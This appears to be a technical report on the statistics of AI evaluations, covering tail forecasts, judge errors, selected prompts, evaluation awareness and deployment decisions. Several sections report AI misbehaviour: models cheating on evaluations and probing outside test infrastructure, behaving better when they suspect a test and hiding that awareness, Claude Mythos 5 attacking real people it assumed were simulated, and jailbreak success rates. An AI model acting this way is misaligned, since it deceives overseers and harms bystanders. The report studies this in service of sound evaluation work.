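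| Good fit | A statistical test does not reject the formula for either model | A heavy tail in scores capped at 1 |
| Stable threshold | The tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points | A difference that appeared at only one of five thresholds |

Even then, the two confidence intervals had to be separate, and the difference in tail index ξ had to exceed 0.10. The bound of about 1,570 tail results per model comes from the formula 15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/(difference)², with a difference of 0.10 and ξ near zero. Heavier tails need more data, about 5,700 tail results per model by the same formula when the average ξ is 0.9.

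Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, so they can't have a heavy tail, but the first fits gave tail indexes between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. For Mistral-Nemo, the model with the highest estimate, many of the worst scores were just below the cap, and moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile changed the tail index from 1.2 to −1. Zhou replaced each score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no cap. At the 99th percentile, the formula then fitted all four models, with tail indexes between −0.18 and zero. These values apply only to the new scale, because taking logarithms makes any heavy tail lighter.

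The threshold check ruled out a difference of 0.139 between two of the models at the 97th percentile. The difference met every other requirement but didn't hold up at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th percentile, so a researcher who had looked only at the 97th could have published a false discovery.

Zhou found no pair of models with a convincing difference in tail index, but this is weak evidence that no difference exists. Only one of the six pairs had sufficiently similar means and tail averages, and its tail indexes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. The 95% interval for that difference extends about 0.16 either way. At the 99th percentile, 30,000 prompts leave 300 tail results per model, fewer than Zhou's minimum of 500.

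### What this means for quantile forecasts

Zhou's results don't refute the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Zhou asked whether two models have different tail shapes, while Jones and colleagues asked how high one model's failure probabilities will go and checked their forecasts against held-out prompts. Their method fixes the tail index at zero instead of estimating it, and fits only the position and slope of the line, which makes the forecast less noisy if zero is about right. An evaluator also doesn't need a tail shape for a quantile within the range of the test, such as the 95th percentile of 1,000 scores.

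Long extrapolations depend on the tail index. By the formula behind Zhou's bound, an estimate of the index from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3. In the worked example, the straight line gives the worst of a million prompts a failure probability of 56%. If the index beyond the highest test score were really 0.3, that probability would be 99%, and if it were −0.3, it would be 18%. The evaluator can't tell from the ten scores which figure is closest.

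An evaluator can test the line on shorter extrapolations. With 10,000 prompts, for instance, one can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the worst of the other 9,000, and repeat with many random splits. If the forecasts are usually within a factor of three of the observed value, a forecast for 100,000 prompts deserves some confidence. A forecast for a billion prompts depends mostly on the assumed tail shape, so the evaluator should publish it with results for several values of ξ.

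All these forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and Angell and colleagues ensured it held by splitting one set of prompts at random. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared forecast error in the password game rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, but attackers adapt to a new model and users find new purposes for it.

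The number n must also count independent prompts. If a million runs consist of 10,000 different prompts repeated 100 times each, the forecast for the worst prompt in the example is 13%, the figure for n = 10,000. That prompt would still almost certainly fail at least once in its 100 runs.

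## Errors that distort tail figures

Every forecast and confidence bound depends on correctly labeling each run as a success or a failure. Judges mislabel some runs, and when failures are rare, the mislabeled runs can outnumber the real failures.

Suppose 0.1% of a system's runs fail, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good runs. In 100,000 runs, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good runs. The evaluator would report a failure rate of 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged runs would be real failures.

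The same judge causes little error when failures are common. If 20% of runs fail, the reported rate is 18.8%, and 96% of the flagged runs are real failures. Agreement with human graders is a poor guide to whether a judge can measure rare failures. When the failure rate is 0.1%, this judge is right on 99% of runs, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%.

False alarms can also hide a real improvement. If a new version of the system fails half as often, the reported rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.04%.

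### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The reported rate is the share of runs that fail and get caught plus the share that succeed and get flagged anyway. Solving for the true rate gives:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%.

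The correction works only if the evaluator knows the false alarm rate very precisely. Suppose people confirm that 1,000 runs are good, and the judge flags ten of them. The exact 95% interval for the judge's false alarm rate is 0.48% to 1.83%. The corrected failure rate is 0.68% at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end, so the system might not fail at all.

Testing the system more doesn't help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge. With a million runs, random sampling error in the reported 1.09% is about 0.02 percentage points either way. Estimating the corrected rate to within 0.05 points would take about 190,000 human-checked good runs.

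Having people review the flagged runs takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 runs and confirm 90 failures, a rate of 0.09%. This is too low because the judge missed ten failures among the 98,911 runs it didn't flag. If the reviewers also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs, they have a 74% chance of finding no failures, which would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate among unflagged runs. The total rate is then unlikely to be much above 0.19%, and the reviewers have read about 4,100 runs instead of 190,000.

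The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a similar problem in its search for models that cheat on evaluations. It revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It presents its counts as lower bounds, which is right, especially since cheating that people notice is probably easier to catch than cheating they miss.

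Missed failures also weaken a result of zero failures. If the judge flags nothing in 1,000 runs, the upper bound of 0.3% applies only to failures the judge would catch. To get a bound for all failures, the evaluator divides 0.3% by the judge's catch rate, which gives 0.33% if the judge catches 90% of failures and 0.6% if it catches half.

### Random errors in graded scores

When the judge gives a grade instead of a pass or fail, random errors cancel out in the mean but not in the tail. The lowest grades go partly to the worst answers and partly to answers that the judge happened to mark too harshly.

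Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and the judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The mean grade is still 80. The true average of the worst 5% of answers is 59.4, but the worst 5% of grades average 56.9.

An evaluator can check for this by grading the lowest-scoring answers again. In the example, the new grades would average 61.5. That is higher than the true tail average, because some of those answers don't belong in the worst 5%, so the true value lies between the original and new averages. A large rise on regrading shows that much of the apparent tail came from the judge. But regrading detects only random errors, so it would miss a judge's consistent bias against a dialect.

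Errors in severity ratings can distort a mean as well. If the judge mistakes one harmless run in 100,000 for a $1 million loss, the average loss rises by $10 per run. The refund assistant that failed on 0.5% of runs, at $20 per failure, had a true average loss of $0.10 per run.

### Sixteen chances to make a mistake

Measures that require every run to pass amplify the effect of grading errors. Suppose a model is always right, but the judge wrongly fails 0.3% of its runs. The model's mean score drops by 0.3 points. If 16 runs must all pass and the errors are independent, its score is 0.997^16, or 95.3%, a loss of 4.7 points.

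The 0.3% comes from a grading audit of *Humanity's First Exam*, whose main measure requires success on 16 runs across four similar prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the exam. Kelly and colleagues then had Claude Fable 5.2 check one answer marked wrong from each of the 1,492 prompt-model combinations that had any. It flagged 3% of the runs marked wrong as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all 58,752 runs.

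The loss on the strict measure is probably smaller than 4.7 points, because grading errors tend to cluster. If the errors come from wrong reference answers, each of which fails all of a model's runs on one prompt, the loss is about 1.2 points. GPT-6.2 Astra was marked wrong in only 2.24% of its runs, so if 3% of those answers were actually correct, its family score of 92.4% would be at most about 1.1 points too low. The 3% may not apply to the best models, though. A perfect model would fail only where the grading is wrong, so grading errors make up a growing share of failures as models improve.

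The audit is a rough check. Fable 5.2, which labeled the causes of failure, also took the exam. The researchers spot-checked its labels but did not have human annotators validate them. They also assumed that all of a model's wrong answers to a prompt had the same cause as the one wrong answer Fable read. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling, the two models agreed on the cause in 84% of cases.

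A bigger limitation is that the audit covered only answers the judge had rejected. If the judge had also wrongly accepted about 0.3% of the answers it passed, the two kinds of error would cancel out in the overall mean. Rechecking only failures can raise the score but never lower it, so evaluators should also recheck a random sample of passes.

Technical failures also affect a larger share of prompt families than of runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its output limit on 2.0% of runs, but those runs affected 14.7% of its prompt families. Errors in the testing software caused only three of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 3,264 runs to fail, but each was in a different family, so they affected 2.2% of its families. Evaluators should record these failures separately from wrong answers. They can rerun any that their own software caused, but an answer cut off by the output limit should still count if users would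 face the same limit.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key marks every correct run on a prompt as a failure, however many runs the evaluator makes. Researchers at Princeton University report that such errors in τ-bench, a customer service test, distorted measures of reliability more than accuracy. The errors particularly hurt predictability, which depends on whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, predictability improved for almost every agent.

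Suppose an agent solves 95% of tasks and states 95% confidence on each, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, its measured success rate drops to 85.5%, and it looks overconfident by 9.5 points. A comparison of accuracy between agents might still hold, since the others would lose about as much, but all of the measured overconfidence would come from the wrong answer keys.

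Wrong answer keys can also make an agent look more consistent. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time should score 0.36 on the Princeton researchers' measure of outcome consistency. If the task's key is wrong, the grader marks every attempt as a failure, and the agent scores a perfect 1.

Errors like these are common in new tests. While preparing *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues audited 251 prompt families that people had found easy to solve, and removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. The typical sign of a wrong reference answer is that several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. People should solve those prompts again without seeing the reference answer. If it turns out to be right, the evaluator has found a weakness that the models share.

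Broken tasks can also provoke unusual behavior. In one cybersecurity evaluation that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. The attempted break-in is evidence about the model's behavior, even though the failure to solve the task isn't evidence about its ability.

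### Prompts chosen because they cause failures

Even with perfect grading, a failure rate applies only to the kind of prompts used to measure it. Evaluators mainly collect prompts either by taking a natural sample, drawn at random from the requests people make, or by adversarial search, in which experts or software look for prompts that make the model fail.

A natural sample can show how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, or put an upper bound on its rate. It is weak evidence about attackers, who send requests that rarely turn up in a random draw. An adversarial search can prove that a failure exists and give the developer an example to fix. If someone measures the prompt it found with fresh runs, that prompt's failure rate also gives a lower bound on the failure probability of the most vulnerable prompt.

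When a team searches for ways to make a model fail, the share of attempts that succeed depends on the team's skill, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. If a team makes the model fail on 200 of 2,000 attempts, the rate is 10%, but a better team might have made it fail on 600. If a search finds no failures, how reassuring that is depends on how much effort went into it.

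Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives examples of harm that call for different methods. A user may deliberately ask for instructions for self-harm or innocently ask for the right dose of a drug. A natural sample suits the question about doses, because the person asking isn't trying to make the model fail. People who want harmful instructions may rephrase a request until it works, so the evaluator has to search for wordings that work, as they would.

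Choosing prompts because a model failed them also exaggerates that model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator runs each prompt four times and keeps those with at least one failure. About 185 prompts qualify, and the model failed 27% of its runs on them. If the evaluator runs them again, the failure rate will fall to about 5%. A drop like this shows that selection created most of the apparent problem.

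Kelly and colleagues avoided this error by scoring new runs. But they used outputs from the tested models when auditing the prompts and deciding which variants to drop, and this could have affected the results slightly.

Oversampling risky prompts is fine if the evaluator knows how common they are in real use. Suppose 0.2% of requests are about drug doses. The evaluator tests 1,000 of these and 1,000 others, and finds failure rates of 5% and 0.1%. The simple average, 2.55%, far overstates the failure rate in real use. Weighting each rate by its share of real requests gives 0.2% × 5% + 99.8% × 0.1%, or about 0.11%. This works because the evaluator chose prompts by topic and can count the topics in usage records. It doesn't work for prompts chosen because models tend to fail them, since the evaluator can't count those in the records.

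### When use differs from the test

A sample that matched real requests in March may not match them in September. Small changes in who uses a system, and for what, can greatly change the tail. Suppose the model does severe harm half the time on a type of request that makes up one in 10,000. If that type grows to one in 1,000, the model's overall success rate drops by less than 0.05 percentage points, while severe failures become ten times as common.

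The test may also differ from use in ways unrelated to the users. Most of the picture prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* use images generated by Gemini, and 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A company that processes customers' photographs could see a higher or lower failure rate. The exam also gave models no tools, so a model that could write a short program to count letters might do better in use. But tools can also make failures worse. A model connected to a payment system can lose money by issuing a wrong refund that someone could have corrected if the model had only drafted it.

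Changing a model's settings can affect strict measures far more than means. When Kelly and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Astra at low reasoning effort, its mean score fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its family pass^4 fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. An operator who chose the model for its consistency and then lowered the reasoning effort to save money would lose much of that consistency.

Providers also replace models. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing the exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so software that still used the old name would have received answers from a different model. The change from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 raised family pass^4 from 49.7% to 73.7%, which is large enough that bounds calculated for one version don't apply to the next.

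Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares AI safety evaluations to laboratory experiments, whose results apply to the conditions tested and need more evidence before being extended to others. For example, a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. In her view, the test can still be a good measure of whether a model can spot such errors.

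An operator can catch changes by recording the exact model version, settings and tools, and rerunning a fixed set of prompts whenever any of these changes. A few hundred runs are enough to catch common failures. To catch rarer ones, the operator has to review usage records or repeat the full test after major changes.

An evaluator can check whether test prompts still match real use by training a simple classifier to tell them from recent real prompts. If the classifier succeeds, the features it relies on show where the test is out of date. The model under test could detect the same features.

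### Models that recognize tests

Many current models notice when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In its own audits, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or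 by how much. It argues that evaluators should want "evaluation invariance," meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. If a model had this property, awareness of a test would not distort its figures.

The effect on a failure rate depends on four numbers. Let a be the share of test runs that the model treats as tests, and b the share of real runs that it mistakes for tests. Let f be its failure rate when it believes it is in a test, and g its failure rate when it doesn't. Then:

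measured rate − rate in use = (a − b) × (f − g)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test cases and 10% of cases in real use, and that it fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't. The test measures a failure rate of 0.136%, but the rate in use is 0.91%, almost seven times as high. The bias disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if it behaves the same whether or not it suspects one.

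The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula, so more runs can't reduce the bias. They make the result more misleading. After 100 clean runs, the upper bound is 3%, which is above the true rate of 0.91%. After a million runs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.129% to 0.143%, so the evaluator would confidently rule out the true rate.

Using only the runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test would avoid the bias in principle, but it would leave only 40 of 1,000 runs, and if all 40 were clean, the upper bound would be 7.2%. The evaluator also can't rely on the model's written reasoning to identify those runs. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their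 awareness.

Some experiments suggest that the bias usually makes models look safer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it. This is the most useful kind of evidence, because changing awareness directly separates its effect from those of other differences between prompts. Developers can change awareness by altering the model's internal activity, but should check that the alteration doesn't affect behavior for unrelated reasons. Outside testers can add or remove cues in the prompts, such as obviously invented company names, and see whether the failure rate changes.

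A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Such attacks may not be mere artifacts of the test, because a model that reaches this conclusion on bad grounds could also reach it in real use, and because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

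Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains this. Either would lead to fewer attacks in the test, so repeating it can't settle the disagreement. They would need to compare how the newer models behave when they have more and less reason to suspect a test, and check records of real use for the same kinds of behavior.

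## Writing the report and deciding on deployment

Suppose a company pays 100,000 supplier invoices a day, and staff prepare each payment by hand at a cost of $5. An AI assistant could prepare the payments instead. If clerks checked each draft at a cost of $2, the company would save $300,000 a day, leaving aside the cost of running the model. If the assistant sent payments without this check, the company would save another $200,000 a day.

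Before testing, the evaluator should write down both decisions and the results that would justify them, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a rule that they satisfy. The rules here depend on how severe a failure is. An ordinary failure, such as a missed discount, costs $100 to correct. A critical failure sends money to the wrong party and loses $50,000 on average. The company sets two acceptance rules:

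- For reviewed drafting, the failures that clerks miss must cost less than $300,000 a day, even if every failure rate is at its upper limit.
- For unattended payments, the 95% upper confidence bound on critical failures must be below one in 25,000 runs. That is four a day, which would cancel the extra saving of $200,000.

Both rules treat the staff's current work as free of errors, so they are stricter than they need to be.

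### One test and two decisions

The evaluator tests the assistant on 2,000 past invoices, and the report begins with one page of results.

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Test | Random sample of 2,000 invoices from the past year, ten runs each |
| Mean failure rate | 0.06% (12 of 20,000 runs), 95% interval 0.01% to 0.21% |
| Invoices with any failure | 0.15% (3 of 2,000), 95% interval 0.03% to 0.44% |
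| Failures on those three invoices | 7, 4 and 1 out of ten runs |
| Severity | 12 ordinary failures, no critical ones |
| Upper bound on critical failures | 0.15% of runs |
| Judge | A program that compares payee, amount and date with the correct payment. It flagged 15 runs, of which staff confirmed 12, and it caught all 300 errors that staff planted |
| Smallest problem the test would probably detect | One that affects every run on 1 in 670 invoices (95% chance of appearing) |
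| Forecast at 100,000 runs a day | About 60 failures, with a range of about 8 to 210 |

The interval for the mean is wide because the failures are concentrated on three invoices. The correlation between runs on the same invoice is about 0.5, so the 20,000 runs provide only as much information as about 3,600 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored this correlation would report an interval of 0.03% to 0.10% and tell the company to expect at most 105 failures a day, half the correct upper limit.

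None of the 2,000 invoices produced a critical failure, so the rule of three, applied to invoices rather than runs, gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the critical failure rate. This bound holds however strongly the runs on one invoice are correlated, because the failure rate per run can't be higher than the share of invoices that would fail at least once in ten runs.

The company also tests its clerks by putting errors into 500 drafts. The clerks miss ten of them, or 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.7%. If the assistant's critical failure rate were at its upper bound of 0.15%, it would make 150 critical failures a day. Clerks who missed 3.7% of these would let through five or six, at a cost of about $280,000. Reviewed drafting therefore passes narrowly, even with both rates at their upper bounds. If the true rates are close to the observed ones, clerks would miss about one ordinary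 failure a day.

The clerk trial is the weakest part of this case. In use, only one draft in about 1,700 would contain a failure, and people who rarely find an error tend to look less carefully. If clerks missed more than 4% of failures, the pessimistic calculation would exceed the limit. The company should keep planting errors after release and track how many the clerks catch.

The bound on critical failures rules out unattended payments, although the mean would allow them. Sixty ordinary failures a day would cost $6,000, far less than the $200,000 the company would save by dropping the check. But the rule requires a bound of one critical failure in 25,000 runs, and even if all 20,000 runs were independent, the bound would be about one in 6,700. The evaluator could have told the company before running the test that no result would satisfy the rule. The company would need to test about 75,000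 different invoices without a critical failure.

So the evaluator should recommend reviewed drafting but not unattended payments. The report should also make clear that the assistant failed the stricter rule because the test was too small to show whether it would make a critical error, not because it made one.

### Results for each prompt

The company can't tell from the one-page summary why three invoices caused all the failures. To find out, it needs a file with the result of every run and features of each invoice, such as its currency and length.

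Suppose the file shows that all three invoices included a credit note, as do 10% of the invoices in the test. The chance that three randomly chosen invoices would all have a credit note is one in 1,000. But if somebody checked 50 features that are each this common, the chance that all three invoices would share at least one by luck would be about 5%. The company should test a fresh set of invoices with credit notes before acting on the pattern. Even if the pattern holds, sending the 10,000 invoices a day that have credit notes back to staff may not be worth the money, because it would give up $30,000 in savings to prevent failures that cost at most about $6,000.

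Burnell and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each test item, because an average can hide important mistakes. In their example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists, but if it also had the individual cases, it could see that the system and the radiologists make different mistakes and are worth using together.

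Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They say researchers are reluctant to report more because labeling the features of each item takes work, conferences limit the length of papers, and others might find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. They also warn that small subgroups can produce chance patterns, and they advise evaluators to choose the important features in advance where possible.

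### What the published guidance recommends

The main US guidance on evaluation reports, NIST's AI 800-2, appears to still be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. Its voluntary practices cover setting objectives, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

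The AI 800-2 draft already covers some of what is in the invoice report. In its March 31 comment, Princeton University quotes advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results," and supports a proposal to release transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. The draft also treats measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend, in its guidance on statistical analysis, reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity alongside average performance. They also want evaluators to run each task several times as a basic requirement, report how much the results vary on each task, and qualify their claims according to whether a person will review the output.

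Of these requests, the distribution of severity is probably the most useful to a decision-maker, because the counts in each severity class, with the number of runs, can support an upper bound on the rate of failures in that class. Transcripts help evaluators assign the classes. The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from τ-bench, the customer service test, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

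Evaluation reports often leave unclear what the mean refers to. A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions.

The failure rate on the test invoices and the failure rate on future invoices can have very different intervals. For the 2,000 invoices in the test, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of repeated runs, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.04% to 0.08%. For future invoices, the evaluator also has to account for chance in which invoices were sampled, and this widens the interval to between 0.01% and 0.21%. The company needs the wider interval because it will be paying future invoices. The narrower one would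 suit someone who wanted to know whether a new version of the assistant does better on the same 2,000 invoices.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. NIST explains that these models require more assumptions about the data than a simple average does, but can reveal faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. Such a model would be less helpful for the invoice test because, with failures on only three invoices, its estimate of how many difficult invoices exist would depend mostly on the assumed distribution of difficulty.

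Guidance on turning results into decisions is harder to find. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes the interpretation of results from its July document and refers readers to NIST's draft and the Princeton study for help with testing agents. An acceptance rule like the company's has to come from the people who know how serious a failure would be.

In its November recommendations, Anthropic says it uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what to work on in the next round of training. It defines a safety evaluation as a measurement of both how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be. It also acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Batalis, who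 compares evaluations to laboratory experiments, similarly suggests that readers ask what a test measured and which claims that supports. The invoice test measured payments on last year's invoices, so it can't support a claim about invoices that criminals forge to deceive the assistant.

### Means in public rankings

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes safety results for 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own benchmarks and runs new releases on them. The tracker's headline figures are means, such as a 1.4% chance that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

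These figures are useful for comparing models, and an average over attacks is closer to a tail measure than an average over ordinary requests is. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan's competition figures suggest that attempts aren't independent in practice. The tracker lists 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, and those who did averaged about 133 breaks each. The 2.8% therefore understates the threat from a skilled attacker and overstates it for most other people. A developer would learn more about the attackers it should worry about from a quantile over participants, such as the success rate of the best 5%.

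Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. That average doesn't show whether the cheating was concentrated in a few scenarios, which would matter to an operator whose work resembles those scenarios.

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a 2024 safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, bases a model's grade on a mean, the share of its replies that violate the benchmark's rules. The top grade, "excellent," requires a share below 0.1%. The other four grades depend on how the model compares with reference models. A model is "very good" if it has less than half as many violations as the reference, "good" at up to 1.5 times as many, "fair" at up to three times, and "poor" beyond that.

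A grade is easy to read, and MLCommons set the limits in advance. But a limit of 0.1% requires a large test. To be 95% confident that a model's true violation rate is below that limit, an evaluator using 12,000 prompts could accept at most six violations. For a single hazard category with 1,000 prompts, even a result with no violations would leave an upper bound of 0.3%. The relative grades are also limited as a basis for deployment decisions, because a model with half as many violations as the reference may still have too many for a particular use.

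### Safety claims that rest on argument

Some risks are too rare or too dangerous to sample. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims about one such risk, misalignment, in words rather than numbers. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concludes that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely."

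Expected harm is a mean, but no test can directly estimate it for a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic instead combines several lines of evidence. For undetected pervasive misalignment, it uses its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Anthropic says each line supports the view that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely," and its overall conclusion is stronger than any of them supports alone.

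That can be reasonable if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment started at one to one, and each of the four lines divided them by three. Together they would reduce the odds to one to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four shared one weakness, the odds might fall only to one to three, a probability of 25%. One possible shared weakness is that models can recognize tests and behave better in them, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

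Outside reviewers can check such arguments, but how much weight their verdict deserves depends on what they could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review for METR that relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

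METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk but not about the threshold. A threshold is most useful when two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it has been crossed, and the company's limit of one critical failure in 25,000 runs meets that standard better than a limit described in words. Anthropic's August report also includes updated thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. When a threshold changes, even for good reasons, the report should give the result under both the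 old threshold and the new one.

Reviewers are getting better access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such reviewers try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. This would work best if developers wrote claims that evidence could contradict. For example, a reviewer can refute a rate of "fewer than one in 25,000" with a count, but a "low" rate is hard to refute because people can disagree about what counts as low.

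### Releasing in stages

A staged release can supply the runs that a test lacks. With reviewed drafting, the company would have 100,000 checked payments after the first day, more than the 75,000 it needed before allowing unattended payments, and nine million after 90 days.

Those nine million runs may provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because many invoices come from the same suppliers and look alike. If the company had 30,000 suppliers and failures depended mainly on the supplier, 90 days without a critical failure would provide roughly as much evidence as 30,000 independent runs. The upper bound on the critical failure rate would be about one in 10,000, which is still too high for unattended payments. Criminals might also send more forged invoices once they learned that nobody was checking, and no amount of reviewed drafting would show how the assistant would respond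 to those.

The company can reduce its dependence on such evidence by limiting how much a failure can cost. Suppose 40% of invoices are for less than $300, and the payment software, not the assistant, refuses to send anything larger without a clerk's approval. The original test included 800 of these small invoices and found no critical failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.37% on the critical failure rate, or about 150 critical failures a day. At $300 each, they would cost at most $45,000. Ordinary failures might add $8,000, while dropping the check on these invoices would save $80,000. The test is therefore large enough to support unattended payments below $300, if the software also limits the total that each payee can receive in a day.

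Each stage needs a rule for going back as well as a rule for moving forward. If ordinary failures doubled from 60 a day to 120, the company's monitoring would detect it within a day or two. But for a critical failure that happens once in a million runs, detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about eight months of data before the change and eight months after it. The limit on payments has to protect the company in the meantime.

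Reviewers of AI developers already use a model's deployment record as evidence about its risk. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is fair evidence against dangers that would show up quickly and visibly, but weaker evidence about sabotage that a model tries to hide. METR also noted mild misaligned behaviors that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

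Monitoring produces evidence only while it is running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that filters for biological weapons content were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report and downgraded its verdict from February. A company that counts clean runs from deployment should check that its monitors covered them, for example by sending known violations every week and confirming that they trigger an alarm.

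Preparing records to share with an outsider can also expose gaps in earlier checks. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident, which its first scan had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### Cost, length and secrecy

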